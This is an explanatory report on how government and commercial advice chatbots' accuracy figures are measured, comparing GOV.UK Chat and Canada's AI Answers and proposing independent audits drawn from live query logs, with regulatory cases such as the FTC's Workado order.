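The helpline is more accurate, but the chatbot gives 195 more people a right answer and 105 more people a wrong one. If getting no answer neither helps nor harms people, the chatbot is better as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1.9 times the benefit of a right one. Helpline advisers can also ask for facts that callers didn't think to mention, an advantage the table leaves out. The two services can work together, with the chatbot answering simple questions so that advisers have more time for the rest.

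The right comparison also changes over time. When Bean and colleagues ran their trial, AI summaries were still uncommon in search results. A control group that used a search engine today would often read an AI-written answer first, so a new trial would partly compare one AI system with another.

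## What do the British and Canadian government figures measure?

The British government reported in March 2026 that GOV.UK Chat, its chatbot for questions about public services, was 90% accurate. The Canadian government reported in December 2025 that a similar chatbot, AI Answers, was 95% accurate in English and 94% in French. The Canadian error rate is about half the British one, but the two rates seem to measure different things. British graders passed an answer only if it met every standard for published guidance, while Canadian graders seem to have passed any answer without an error. Only 66% of the Canadian answers were fully correct and useful.

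### The questions behind the British figure

GOV.UK Chat searches for passages on GOV.UK, the government's main website, and a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic writes an answer from them. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it. The 90% comes from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which also describes two pilots:

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
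|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Reviewed for quality | 1,084 question-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |

The Government Digital Service (GDS) doesn't say which sample produced the 90%. It calls this its "latest figure", which suggests the app pilot. But the 90% could also have come from GDS's unpublished test sets, which pair questions with ideal answers, according to *DSIT*, GDS's official record of how the chatbot worked in October 2025.

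The source matters because people asked different kinds of questions in the web pilot and in the app. The web pilot appears to be the private beta of November 2024, which was meant to help people "with business queries", according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). ICAEW's *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024) describes a trial for up to 15,000 people with questions about business rules and support. Since the chatbot's release in the GOV.UK app, people have asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

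The app pilot is probably closer to current use, but all 641 users had Apple devices and had agreed to try an unreleased app. People comfortable with technology may phrase their questions more clearly than average, which would raise accuracy, but testers may also ask odd questions to see how the app responds, which would lower it.

GDS doesn't say how it chose the 1,084 pairs, which are less than 5% of the questions in the web pilot. The 1,338 questions are half of those in the app pilot and may be all the in-scope ones, in which case nobody could have picked only easy ones. For either sample, the 95% confidence interval would be only about plus or minus two percentage points, so sampling error matters less than the choice of questions.

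### The 12% without an answer

GDS reports separately that GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% covers only answered questions, the chatbot answered about 79% of in-scope questions accurately (0.88 × 0.90), answered about 9% inaccurately or incompletely, and did not answer the other 12%.

GDS doesn't say whether the 90% leaves out unanswered questions, but the figure seems to. If graders had counted every unanswered question as a failure, accuracy could not have exceeded 88%. The 90% could still include unanswered questions if it came from a different sample, or if graders counted some refusals as accurate, such as a correct statement that GOV.UK has no guidance on a subject.

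The 88% also depends on what GDS counts as in scope. The chatbot rejects any message containing a phone number, email address or card number. It treats requests for advice differently from requests for information, and a final check can withhold an answer the model has written. GDS doesn't say how it counts these cases.

A writer testing the chatbot for the consumer group Which? asked how to reduce the inheritance tax on her estate. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On the third attempt, it said its response had not met its content guidelines and suggested rephrasing. She then asked how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes, and still got no answer. If GDS classes her question as a request for advice, it may be out of scope, in which case the refusals would not lower the 88% or the 90%.

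### How GDS graded the answers

GDS's assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it "meets all the standards of published content". This strict rule keeps the accuracy figure down, and answers often fail it because they address only part of the question.

The reference standard is GOV.UK's own guidance, so an answer that repeats an outdated page could be marked accurate. The chatbot doesn't use the detailed manuals that HMRC, the tax authority, publishes for its staff, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). An answer could therefore match the general guidance but miss an exception found only in a manual.

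Subject experts and automated tools both graded answers, but the Government Digital Service (GDS) hasn't published how much of the grading each did. According to the October 2025 record, LLM judges compared versions of the chatbot during development, and people graded answers to produce performance estimates. If GDS kept to this division, the 90% figure rests mainly on human judgment. *govuk-chat-evaluation*, GDS's description of its testing software, mentions Amazon's Nova models as possible judges. GDS hasn't published error rates for its human or automated graders, so outsiders can't correct the 90% figure for grading mistakes.

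GDS says that accuracy rose from 76%, its "earliest benchmark", to 90%. But *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2024), a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, says that the chatbot was accurate 80% of the time in its first user test, in November 2023. The 76% and 80% figures may come from different questions or different rules. A reader can't tell how much of the 14-point rise reflects a better chatbot without knowing whether the 76% and 90% figures come from the same questions and rules.

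Reusing the same test questions could also have inflated the rise, but GDS's policy against fixes aimed at specific queries should limit this. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* says staff can't make such fixes because every change has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages.

GDS described GOV.UK Chat as "beating industry standards" in October 2025 and as "in line with industry benchmarks" in March 2026, without naming the standards or benchmarks. It also says the chatbot scores higher than popular AI assistants on government questions, but gives no scores or answer rates for those assistants.

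### Tests since the launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) released the chatbot quietly in March 2026 and launched it officially on May 14. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance that we achieved in our recent pilot" but gives no number. GDS doesn't appear to have published a newer accuracy figure.

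The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested the chatbot in May with a range of common tax questions. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers:

- Someone with £5,000 in bank interest asks whether they need to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly said that the threshold for savings income was £10,000, and added that other factors might still require a return. The group called this answer comprehensive and useful.
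- Someone asks whether giving a house to their sister would lead to capital gains tax, which people pay on the increase in an asset's value. The chatbot said that no tax would arise. In fact, the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.
- Someone with a pension of £33,000 asks whether they have to give back their winter fuel payment. The chatbot began with a confident "No". But repayment depends on total taxable income, and a person with this pension and more than £2,000 of other income would be over the £35,000 limit.

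The capital gains answer is wrong by any of the standards used for advice chatbots. The winter fuel answer is harder to grade, because it then suggested checking whether the user's income was over the threshold and linked to the right guidance. A grader might pass the answer as a whole, or fail it because of what a hurried pensioner would take from it.

The group concluded that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but cautioned that its sample was much smaller than GDS's and covered only tax. It didn't publish the number of questions or the share answered correctly. A few bad answers don't show that accuracy is below 90%. Someone who asks 20 unrelated questions of a chatbot that is right 90% of the time has about a 61% chance of getting at least two faulty answers.

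The group could also be right about tax while GDS is right overall. Suppose 30% of questions are about tax, and the chatbot gets 75% of those right. It would still reach 90% overall if it got about 96% of the others right. GDS could settle this by publishing its accuracy for each topic.

Other testers found similar omissions. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) relays a report in The Times that the tax expert Dan Neidle had received misleading answers to some tax questions. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* describes an exchange, also from The Times's coverage, in which a parent's income was due to rise from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly said they would still qualify for tax-free childcare because no upper income limit affected them at that level. The parent would lose eligibility only if their adjusted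 income went over £100,000, so the conclusion may have been right. But the answer didn't mention the limit, and a little savings interest could have put the parent over it.

The Which? writer got a good answer about new rules for digital tax records and a fairly good one about tax on rent. The rent answer gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance and the registration deadline, but left out that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses. Which? called the answer "technically correct". Whether GDS would count it as accurate depends on how its assessors judge completeness.

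In a parliamentary answer in March 2026, another minister mentioned "independent evaluation" (Lloyd, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The government's AI Security Institute did the outside work that GDS has described in most detail. It tested safety and resistance to misuse, which doesn't show how often ordinary answers are right.

### A public benchmark of government questions

The Open Data Institute, a London non-profit, led the development of a much larger test, CitizenQuery-UK, which has 22,066 questions and answers about British public services. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 11 general-purpose language models but not for GOV.UK Chat, so the results can't confirm or contradict the 90% figure.

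The researchers collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write nine questions for each, with an expected answer drawn from the page. The model imitated the style of real requests for advice on Reddit and other forums, and each question had an imagined asker with a given age, education and income. Because every page has nine questions, a page about an obscure licence counts as much as one about the State Pension, and the mix of questions reflects the website's structure rather than the public's needs.

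Another language model then split each answer under test into separate claims and judged which ones the expected answer supported. The score combines two measures:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the expected answer (at most 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer has five facts. A model covers all five but makes eight claims, six of which are supported. Precision is 0.75 and recall is 1, so the score is 0.86. The score would be the same whether the other two claims were harmless extra details or wrong deadlines. An average score of 0.86 therefore doesn't mean that 86% of answers were right.

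With only a basic instruction, the models' average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Answers varied widely in quality. For example, ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but averaged only 0.81, so a minority of its answers must have been very poor. Every model answered more than 98% of the questions. The Open Data Institute lists errors such as Llama 3.1 8B saying that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, and Qwen3 32B telling a pregnant woman that a grant was available in Scotland when it wasn't.

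The grading looks lenient. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained on average about 17 more claims than the expected answers, which were only about 500 characters long. A score of 0.87 requires that, on average, at least 77% of an answer's claims counted as supported, and such short texts seem unlikely to support so many. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the 11 models tested and came third. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers. They checked 100 grading outputs by hand and report strong agreement on which claims were supported, but they don't give an error rate.

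GDS could still run GOV.UK Chat on this benchmark and have people grade a sample of the answers. The result would show how GOV.UK Chat compares with general assistants on the same questions. The researchers have kept one set of questions private, so no one could tune a chatbot to them.

### The comparison with human advisers

Around the time of the launch, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context", according to Public Sector Network. GDS's accounts of the pilots and the launch don't support the comparison, because they include no accuracy figure for human advisers.

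Murray's claim may still be true of some questions. Auditors phoned the Canadian tax agency's contact centres over four months in 2025. Agents gave accurate answers to just over 54% of general questions about business tax or benefits, but only 17% of those about individual tax, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres are not providing taxpayers with timely and accurate information*. Callers who chose to speak to an agent in 2024–25 waited 31 minutes on average. If British helplines were this poor, a chatbot with 90% accuracy would be far more accurate.

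But those figures come from another country, with different questions and graders. The same auditors found that agents were much more accurate on questions about a caller's own account. GOV.UK Chat can't see anyone's account, and GDS found that some pilot users wanted an adviser who could. So a comparison would favour the chatbot if it covered only general questions, and people if it included account questions. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) refers to its agents' "high accuracy results". A different mix of questions might explain some of its disagreement with the auditors.

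The audit also tested Charlie, the tax agency's older chatbot, on six tax questions. Charlie answered two accurately, while other public AI tools answered five, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025). Six questions give a poor estimate of Charlie's accuracy. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 70%, compared with 44% to 97% for the other tools. The result is still a good reason to investigate Charlie further.

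### Canada's 95% and 94%

The chatbot AI Answers searches Canadian government websites and uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write short answers. The Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* reports on a 19-day trial in June and July 2025, in which a pop-up on the government's sign-in page invited visitors to try the chatbot. Experts then graded the answers to 800 questions with help from government departments, and found 95% accuracy in English and 94% in French.

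The questions came from members of the public with real problems, which is better than using questions invented by staff. But people on a sign-in page are already dealing with the government, and often have trouble with their accounts. About 42% of the questions concerned immigration, 25% employment and social benefits, and 22% tax and other revenue services. This mix of topics could make the accuracy figure higher or lower than it would be for all visitors to the website.

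Partway through the trial, the team also changed which questions the chatbot would accept. In June, 12% of questions were only one or two words long, and in July the team blocked very short questions. It also cut the maximum length from 400 characters to 260, because longer questions were often confusing or included attempts to manipulate the system. Both changes removed difficult questions, so they probably raised accuracy. The figures combine results from before and after the changes.

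The length limit could exclude people with complicated circumstances. The service's example question comes from someone who has direct deposit for tax refunds but still gets their pension by cheque. That question is about 225 characters long, so one more sentence of background could put it over the limit.

The team doesn't report what share of questions the chatbot answers. The chatbot sometimes replies that it found nothing on government websites, asks for more details, or refers the user to a provincial government. It also blocks questions that contain personal information. If it left 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, as GOV.UK Chat does, and the 94% covered only the questions it answered, about 83% of in-scope questions would have got an accurate answer.

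Another 8.4% of questions were in 19 other languages. The team says accuracy was lower for these, but gives no number. If it was 75%, including them would lower the accuracy figure only from 95% for English to about 93% overall. But people who asked in those languages would have received wrong answers five times as often as people who asked in English.

The team calls the similar results in English and French "rare in AI applications, where French typically shows 20% higher error rates". But AI Answers was 95% accurate in English and 94% in French, which is 5 and 6 errors per hundred, so in relative terms its error rate was also 20% higher in French. The comparison makes sense only if the team means 20 percentage points.

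### Accurate answers and "golden" answers

In a later version of the report, the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) added results from two more trials and applied a stricter measure to the first two. Under this measure, an answer is "golden" if it is fully correct and useful.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
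| Pages with an invitation | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Graded | 800 | 994 | 1,155 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Golden answers | 66% | 80.5% | Not given |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The office also reports that the error rate fell from 6% to 5% between the first two trials. The accuracy and error rates add up to 100%, which implies that any answer without an error counted as accurate, even if it was incomplete or unhelpful. In the first trial, about 28% of answers were accurate in this sense but not golden.

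Some of their faults were probably minor. In the third trial, graders' most common complaint was that a link led to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed. An answer like that might pass under GDS's rule, so the golden share isn't an exact equivalent of the British 90%. GDS would fail an answer that dealt with only part of the question, but such an answer might count as accurate in the Canadian figure. The true equivalent for the first trial probably lies between 66% and 94%, a range too wide to show which chatbot was better.

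The number of graded answers in the first trial is also uncertain. The office gives it as 800, which would be 45% of the 1,763 questions, but elsewhere on the same page it says that experts evaluated 13%, or about 230. It also says that experts evaluated 30% of questions across all three trials, which fits 230 but not 800. The 800 may be a count of sentences. Fast, the chatbot's architect, says in the talk *Sentence by sentence* that graders score each sentence and link separately. Answers are usually no longer than four sentences. The 95% interval for the 94% figure would be about 1.6 points either way with 800 graded answers, and about 3 points with 230.

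The office doesn't say whether it chose the graded answers at random. In the third trial, departments evaluated at least 25% of the questions about their own content. Unlike graders who rely only on the published page, their experts know the rules well enough to notice when the page is wrong, and one department discovered outdated instructions for submitting forms. But a department may be inclined to pass answers that repeat its own wording.

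In the third trial, software graded some answers by reusing the score an expert had given to a closely similar answer. The reused score could be wrong if the two answers differed in one date or amount, but the software assigned only 174 of the 1,155 grades. Even if it passed all 174, accuracy on the expert-graded answers would be about 96.1%, so reusing scores had little effect on the 96.7% figure.

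Chance could produce a rise about as large as the one from 95% to 96.7%. The questions also changed, since the third trial drew many visitors from pages about employment insurance and public service pensions. But positive user feedback fell from 88% to 65%. The office writes that satisfaction "remained strong" even though the topics were more complex. Harder topics may explain the fall, or users may have been judging whether the answer was useful or whether they liked it, while the graders looked for errors.

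FWD50's *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026), the description of a conference session held in July, gives 96.7% as the accuracy across four trials with more than 8,000 questions, but that figure is the third trial's result. The average for the first three trials, weighted by the number of graded answers, is about 95.5%, and a fourth trial with only a few hundred questions couldn't have raised it to 96.7%.

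The AI Answers team has also compared its chatbot with ChatGPT. In the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), the product manager says that ChatGPT scored about 56% on a standard set of common questions, and his colleague then explains how AI Answers gets more than 90%. The speakers don't give AI Answers' score on the standard set, and the published figures above 90% come from questions that users asked in the trials. The comparison would be fair only if both chatbots had answered the same questions.

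All these results come from trials. According to Canada.ca, the Canadian government expected to launch AI Answers in the 2026–27 fiscal year. After a launch, users would ask new questions, and the chatbot might run on a new model.

### The two figures side by side

The table applies the same questions to GOV.UK Chat's 90% and to the 95% and 94% from AI Answers' first trial.

| Question | GOV.UK Chat | AI Answers |
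|---|---|---|
| Who asked the questions? | Recruited pilot users, though GDS doesn't say which sample gave the 90%. Could raise or lower it. | Visitors to a sign-in page. Could raise or lower the figures. |
| What happened to unanswered questions? | 12% of in-scope questions got no answer. If the 90% leaves them out, about 79% got an accurate answer. | No answer rate. The team blocked very short and long questions partway through, which probably raised the figures. |
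| What counted as right? | Meeting all the standards of published guidance. Lowers the figure compared with a looser rule, but outdated guidance could raise it. | Apparently, any answer without an error. Raises the figures, since only 66% of answers were fully correct and useful. |
| Which answers did graders check? | Selection not explained. Could raise or lower the figure. | 800 or about 230, selection not explained. The figures leave out 19 languages with lower accuracy. |
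| Who graded them? | Experts and automated tools, with no published error rates. Could raise or lower the figure. | Experts working with departments, with no published error rates. Could raise or lower the figures. |
| How far could chance move it? | About 2 points either way, if it comes from a pilot sample. | About 1.6 points either way with 800 answers, or 3 with 230, and more for each language separately. |
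| Has anyone outside government checked it? | Small tests found serious errors on tax but can't give a rate. CitizenQuery-UK didn't include it. | No published outside test of its accuracy. |

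## What should a deployer publish, and who can make it do so?

Much of the doubt about the British and Canadian figures comes from missing information, such as how staff chose the answers to grade. Medical journals had the same problem with diagnostic studies, so researchers developed two kinds of tool. A reporting checklist sets out the facts that a paper should contain. Because a fully reported study can still be badly designed, a risk-of-bias tool helps readers judge whether the design could have distorted the result.

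### Medicine's tools

The main checklist for diagnostic studies is STARD, which dates from 2003 and has had 30 items since its revision in 2015. Under STARD, researchers should state how they recruited patients, what the people reading the test knew about the diagnosis, how they handled unclear or missing results, and how they chose the sample size. They should also include a diagram that accounts for every patient and a table comparing test results with the reference standard. A chatbot deployer that published only the diagram and the table would tell readers more than most deployers do. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for AI-based tests, adds items on datasets and on fairness between groups.

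Checklists seem to improve reporting only a little. In a 2014 review, Korevaar and colleagues found that papers published after the first version of STARD reported an average of 1.4 more of its 25 items than earlier papers. Even that gain may have had other causes, since the review compared papers from different years.

QUADAS-2, from 2011, is the usual tool for judging bias in diagnostic studies. Reviewers rate a study's risk of bias as low, high or unclear in four domains, each of which has a counterpart for chatbots:

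| Domain | For a diagnostic study | For a chatbot's accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did researchers enrol every eligible patient or a random sample, including the difficult cases? | Did staff take a random sample of users' questions, including the vague and difficult ones? |
| Index test | Did people read the test without knowing the diagnosis, using a cut-off fixed in advance? | Did staff fix the chatbot's version and settings in advance, and grade the answer a user would have seen? |
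| Reference standard | Is the standard likely to be right, and did people apply it without knowing the test result? | Is the standard likely to be right, and did someone settle the right answer before seeing the chatbot's? |
| Flow and timing | Did every patient get the same standard at about the same time as the test, and does the analysis include them all? | Did graders use one standard for every answer, apply the rules in force that day, and keep unanswered questions in the total? |

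Reviewers also rate the first three domains for applicability, or how well the study fits the reader's question. A well-run test on business owners' questions could have a low risk of bias but apply poorly to pensioners.

### Checklists for chatbot studies

The CHART Collaborative, an international group of researchers, published a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Its explanatory paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), lists 12 items with 39 subitems. About a dozen of the subitems bear on a deployer's figure. Researchers should state the chatbot's version, the dates of the test, the source of the questions, the standard for a correct answer, who graded the answers, and whether the graders knew which chatbot had produced them. They should also publish all the answers, explain how the wrong ones differed from that standard, and report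 any that could cause harm. The checklist has no separate item for questions the chatbot did not answer.

The group illustrates the checklist with an invented study in which a chatbot gives correct advice on 58 of 60 appendicitis cases, or 97%. The researchers had revised their prompts to get the best response from the model, the graders knew which chatbot they were grading, and nobody checked whether it would answer the same way twice. The group warns that its examples are not models of good method. But a reader who knew these facts could at least treat the 97% with caution and calculate its 95% interval, which runs from about 89% to 99%.

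*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (2026) presents a tool for judging bias in studies where people grade a language model's answers to medical questions. Its five domains are the questions, the reference answers, the model's answers, the graders and the outcomes. If a study doesn't report enough to judge a domain, reviewers rate that domain "unclear". Most deployers' figures would get that rating on most domains.

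Several of the Alberta researchers' warnings apply to deployers. Staff may get a higher score than the chatbot earns in real use if they correct users' spelling, split a long question into parts, or generate several answers and grade only the best. The researchers also advise checking whether blinding worked, for example by asking graders if they could tell which answers came from AI, as Doctronic's reviewing physician could.

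Four physicians tried the tool on 16 studies, two of them rating each study separately. They agreed on 86% of ratings overall (kappa 0.70), but on only 69% of ratings of how the graded answers were chosen (kappa 0.30). The researchers call that part of the tool experimental, and they say the tool needs adapting and testing before anyone uses it outside medicine. They also write that QUADAS-2 and similar tools don't cover the choice of questions. The wording of those tools doesn't, but the patient selection domain fits that choice well when the chatbot is the test, because the questions take the place of the patients.

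All these tools were made for research papers, which an editor can send back, but nobody has to approve a figure on a deployer's own website. Even with editors, standards are low. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* cites a review of 168 studies of language models' answers to clinical questions, which rated only 40 as having a low risk of bias.

### An audit from live logs

A deployer can meet most of these standards by auditing its own log of users' questions:

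1. Before looking at any answers, staff write down which questions are in scope, what counts as a right answer, and when they will publish the result.
2. A program sorts a recent month's questions by topic and risk, then picks some at random from each group. It keeps any earlier messages that a question depends on.
3. Staff keep every in-scope question in the sample, including those that the chatbot refused, a filter blocked or a fault interrupted.
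4. An expert who hasn't seen the chatbot's answer works out from the law or the medical evidence what a right answer must contain.
5. Two graders mark each answer separately against the written rule, without knowing which version of the chatbot wrote it. A third person settles disagreements.
6. A senior expert regrades a random sample of the passes and fails, since two graders can make the same mistake. If an LLM judge does some of the grading, staff measure its error rates against human grades from the same sample.
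7. The deployer publishes the counts for each group, and an overall figure weighted to match the log, with confidence intervals.

The number of questions needed depends on the margin of error *d* and the expected share of right answers *p*:

number of questions = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

| Expected share right | Questions needed for ±2 points |
|---|---|
| 95% | 457 |
| 90% | 865 |
| 80% | 1,537 |
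| 50% | 2,401 |

Here *p* is the share of all in-scope questions that get a right answer. If that share is about 79% for GOV.UK Chat, an audit would need nearly 1,600 questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is roughly true of a random sample from a large log because few of the questions will come from the same user.

Sampling by group makes it possible to examine rare but risky questions more closely. Suppose a benefits chatbot's log is 70% routine questions, 25% questions about personal circumstances and 5% high-risk questions, such as those about appeals and penalties. An audit of 1,200 questions might give these results:

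| Kind of question | Sampled | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 552 | 18 | 30 | 92% ± 2.2 points |
| Personal circumstances | 400 | 304 | 46 | 50 | 76% ± 4.2 points |
| High-risk | 200 | 140 | 20 | 40 | 70% ± 6.4 points |

When the sample is weighted to match the log, 86.9% of questions got a right answer (give or take 1.9 points), 5.5% got a wrong one and 7.6% got none. The deployer could still advertise that 94% of the chatbot's answers were right, because readers could see from the same table that this figure leaves out the questions that got no answer. A simple random sample of 1,200 would have included only about 60 high-risk questions, and the margin of error for that group would have been nearly 12 points.

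Along with the table, the deployer should publish the dates, the chatbot's version, the grading rule, how often the graders agreed, what the regrading found and a description of each serious error. All of this would fit on two or three pages.

### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Expert time is the main cost. If an expert needs 20 minutes to decide the right answer to each question and each grader needs 5 minutes per answer, the audit above would take about 580 hours, or £29,000 at £50 an hour, plus some time for disagreements and regrading. If a small charity can't afford that, it could grade a quarter as many questions and accept a margin of error of about four points.

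Large deployers can't easily object to the cost, because they already do most of the work. The British and Canadian teams and Thomson Reuters have each graded hundreds of answers, and publishing the counts would have added little expense.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because people tell an advice chatbot about their illnesses, debts and immigration status. Staff can remove names and account numbers before grading, but they must keep the facts that affect the answer, such as age or income, and a combination of these may identify someone. So outside graders can work on the deployer's premises under a duty of confidentiality. The published report needs only counts, and staff can merge very small groups. If users can opt out of having their questions reviewed, the deployer should say how many did, since people with sensitive problems may opt out more often.

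A company may also want to keep its query mix secret, because rivals could learn from it what customers want. But query counts for a few broad groups reveal little about customers and nothing about how the product works. A company that won't publish even those counts can show the details to an auditor in confidence.

### The Workado order

In the United States, regulators have already acted against companies over accuracy figures. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a program that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The program isn't an advice chatbot, but the claim is of the same kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported. In April 2025 the FTC said independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53% on general-purpose text.

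The alleged fault was a spectrum effect. According to the complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, the model had been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, and Workado had not tested whether it was equally accurate on the marketing and other plain text that customers usually submitted.

An FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", but the agency describes the 53% in two ways. Its press release applies the figure to general-purpose content, while the summary in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) applies it to AI-generated text. If the test used only AI-generated text, the 53% is the detector's sensitivity. A detector that caught 53% of AI-written texts and never flagged a human-written one would be right 76.5% of the time on an even mix of AI-written and human-written texts, which is well above a coin toss but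 far below 98%.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC gave the order final approval in August 2025. Workado must have "competent and reliable" evidence at the time it makes any claim about how well its detectors work. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it must keep its test data, any statistical analysis (including two-by-two tables) and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected use. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, including complaints. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

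This list would be a good guide for chatbot deployers, but Workado doesn't have to publish any of the material. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one of them also wanted Workado to disclose on its website how effective its detectors are. The FTC declined, saying the order already offered enough protection. The agency's earlier summary said Workado would have to post a statement about the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim, but the final order doesn't require this.

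It is also unclear how much evidence is enough. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises clients that standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

Texas obtained more disclosure in a September 2024 case. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. After an investigation, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, said the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which used the product.

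Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports that the company complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the settlement, which didn't mention the safety of its products. The company also said that no industry-wide system existed for classifying such errors by risk, so it had spent several years developing its own.

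That is a fair defence against a charge of dishonesty, but it also means hospitals could not interpret the figure without knowing which errors Pieces counted as severe, and whether the 100,000 referred to summaries or to statements within them. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A rate of 1 per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 severe errors. If the rate were per statement, and each summary made 20 statements, it would mean about 1,080.

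The settlement involved no payment. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that for five years Pieces must either define any such measure it advertises and disclose how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor. The auditor option suits a company that wants to keep its methods secret. Pieces must also tell customers about the product's intended purpose, its known limitations and any harmful uses it could reasonably foresee.

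### Later cases and other ways to compel disclosure

More recent cases have mostly concerned other kinds of claim. In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI marketing service (FTC, 2026). At least eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, and Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). California sued the company in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims (KSBY, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). Similar laws could apply to a misleading accuracy figure.

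The FTC has also proposed a policy on AI accuracy. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that companies could face action if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with certain state laws. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. A rule like the one in the Pieces settlement largely avoids this objection, because a regulator can require a company to explain how it calculated a percentage without ruling on which answers were right.

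Consumer protection laws are aimed at businesses, so they do little to check a government's claims about its own chatbot. Legislators and national auditors are better placed to demand the counts behind those claims. British ministers have answered parliamentary questions about GOV.UK Chat's accuracy, and Canada's auditor general has tested the tax agency's older chatbot.

Buyers and licensing bodies can act before any harm occurs. A hospital or law firm can refuse to buy a chatbot unless the seller agrees in the contract to share the audit results. Utah similarly required Doctronic to report how often physicians agreed with its AI's approvals and refusals.

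### Who should do the testing?

A deployer has the log, so it can test the chatbot on real questions, but it also benefits from a high accuracy figure. It makes dozens of small decisions about scope, grading and exclusions, and staff who want a good result may decide unclear cases in the chatbot's favour without meaning to deceive.

Outsiders have less reason to flatter the chatbot, but they usually have to guess what users ask. A company can also deny them access, as Thomson Reuters did at first with the legal researchers. Outsiders may have interests of their own. Oumi, which tested Google's AI Overviews, makes a claim-checking model, so finding many unsupported claims was good publicity for it. An auditor paid by the deployer may hope for repeat business. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* also warns that companies have cited peer-reviewed evaluations as proof that their models were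 "independently audited".

It is better for the deployer to supply the log and for an outside auditor to draw the sample, oversee the grading and publish the result, whatever it is. Someone other than the deployer, such as a regulator or a group of customers, should ideally choose the auditor.

The auditor also needs to know that the log is complete. To check, it can ask the chatbot 50 questions as an ordinary user and later look for them in the log. If the deployer had deleted a random 10% of entries, the auditor would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding all 50. Some of the questions should be ones the chatbot is likely to get wrong, since the deployer would have the most reason to delete those.

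A deployer that can't afford a full outside audit can grade the answers itself and have an outsider regrade a random 100 of those it passed. If none are wrong, then by the rule of three, probably no more than about 3% of all the passes are mistakes. If 15 are wrong, a reported accuracy of 90% would fall to about 76.5%, unless the deployer had also failed some correct answers.
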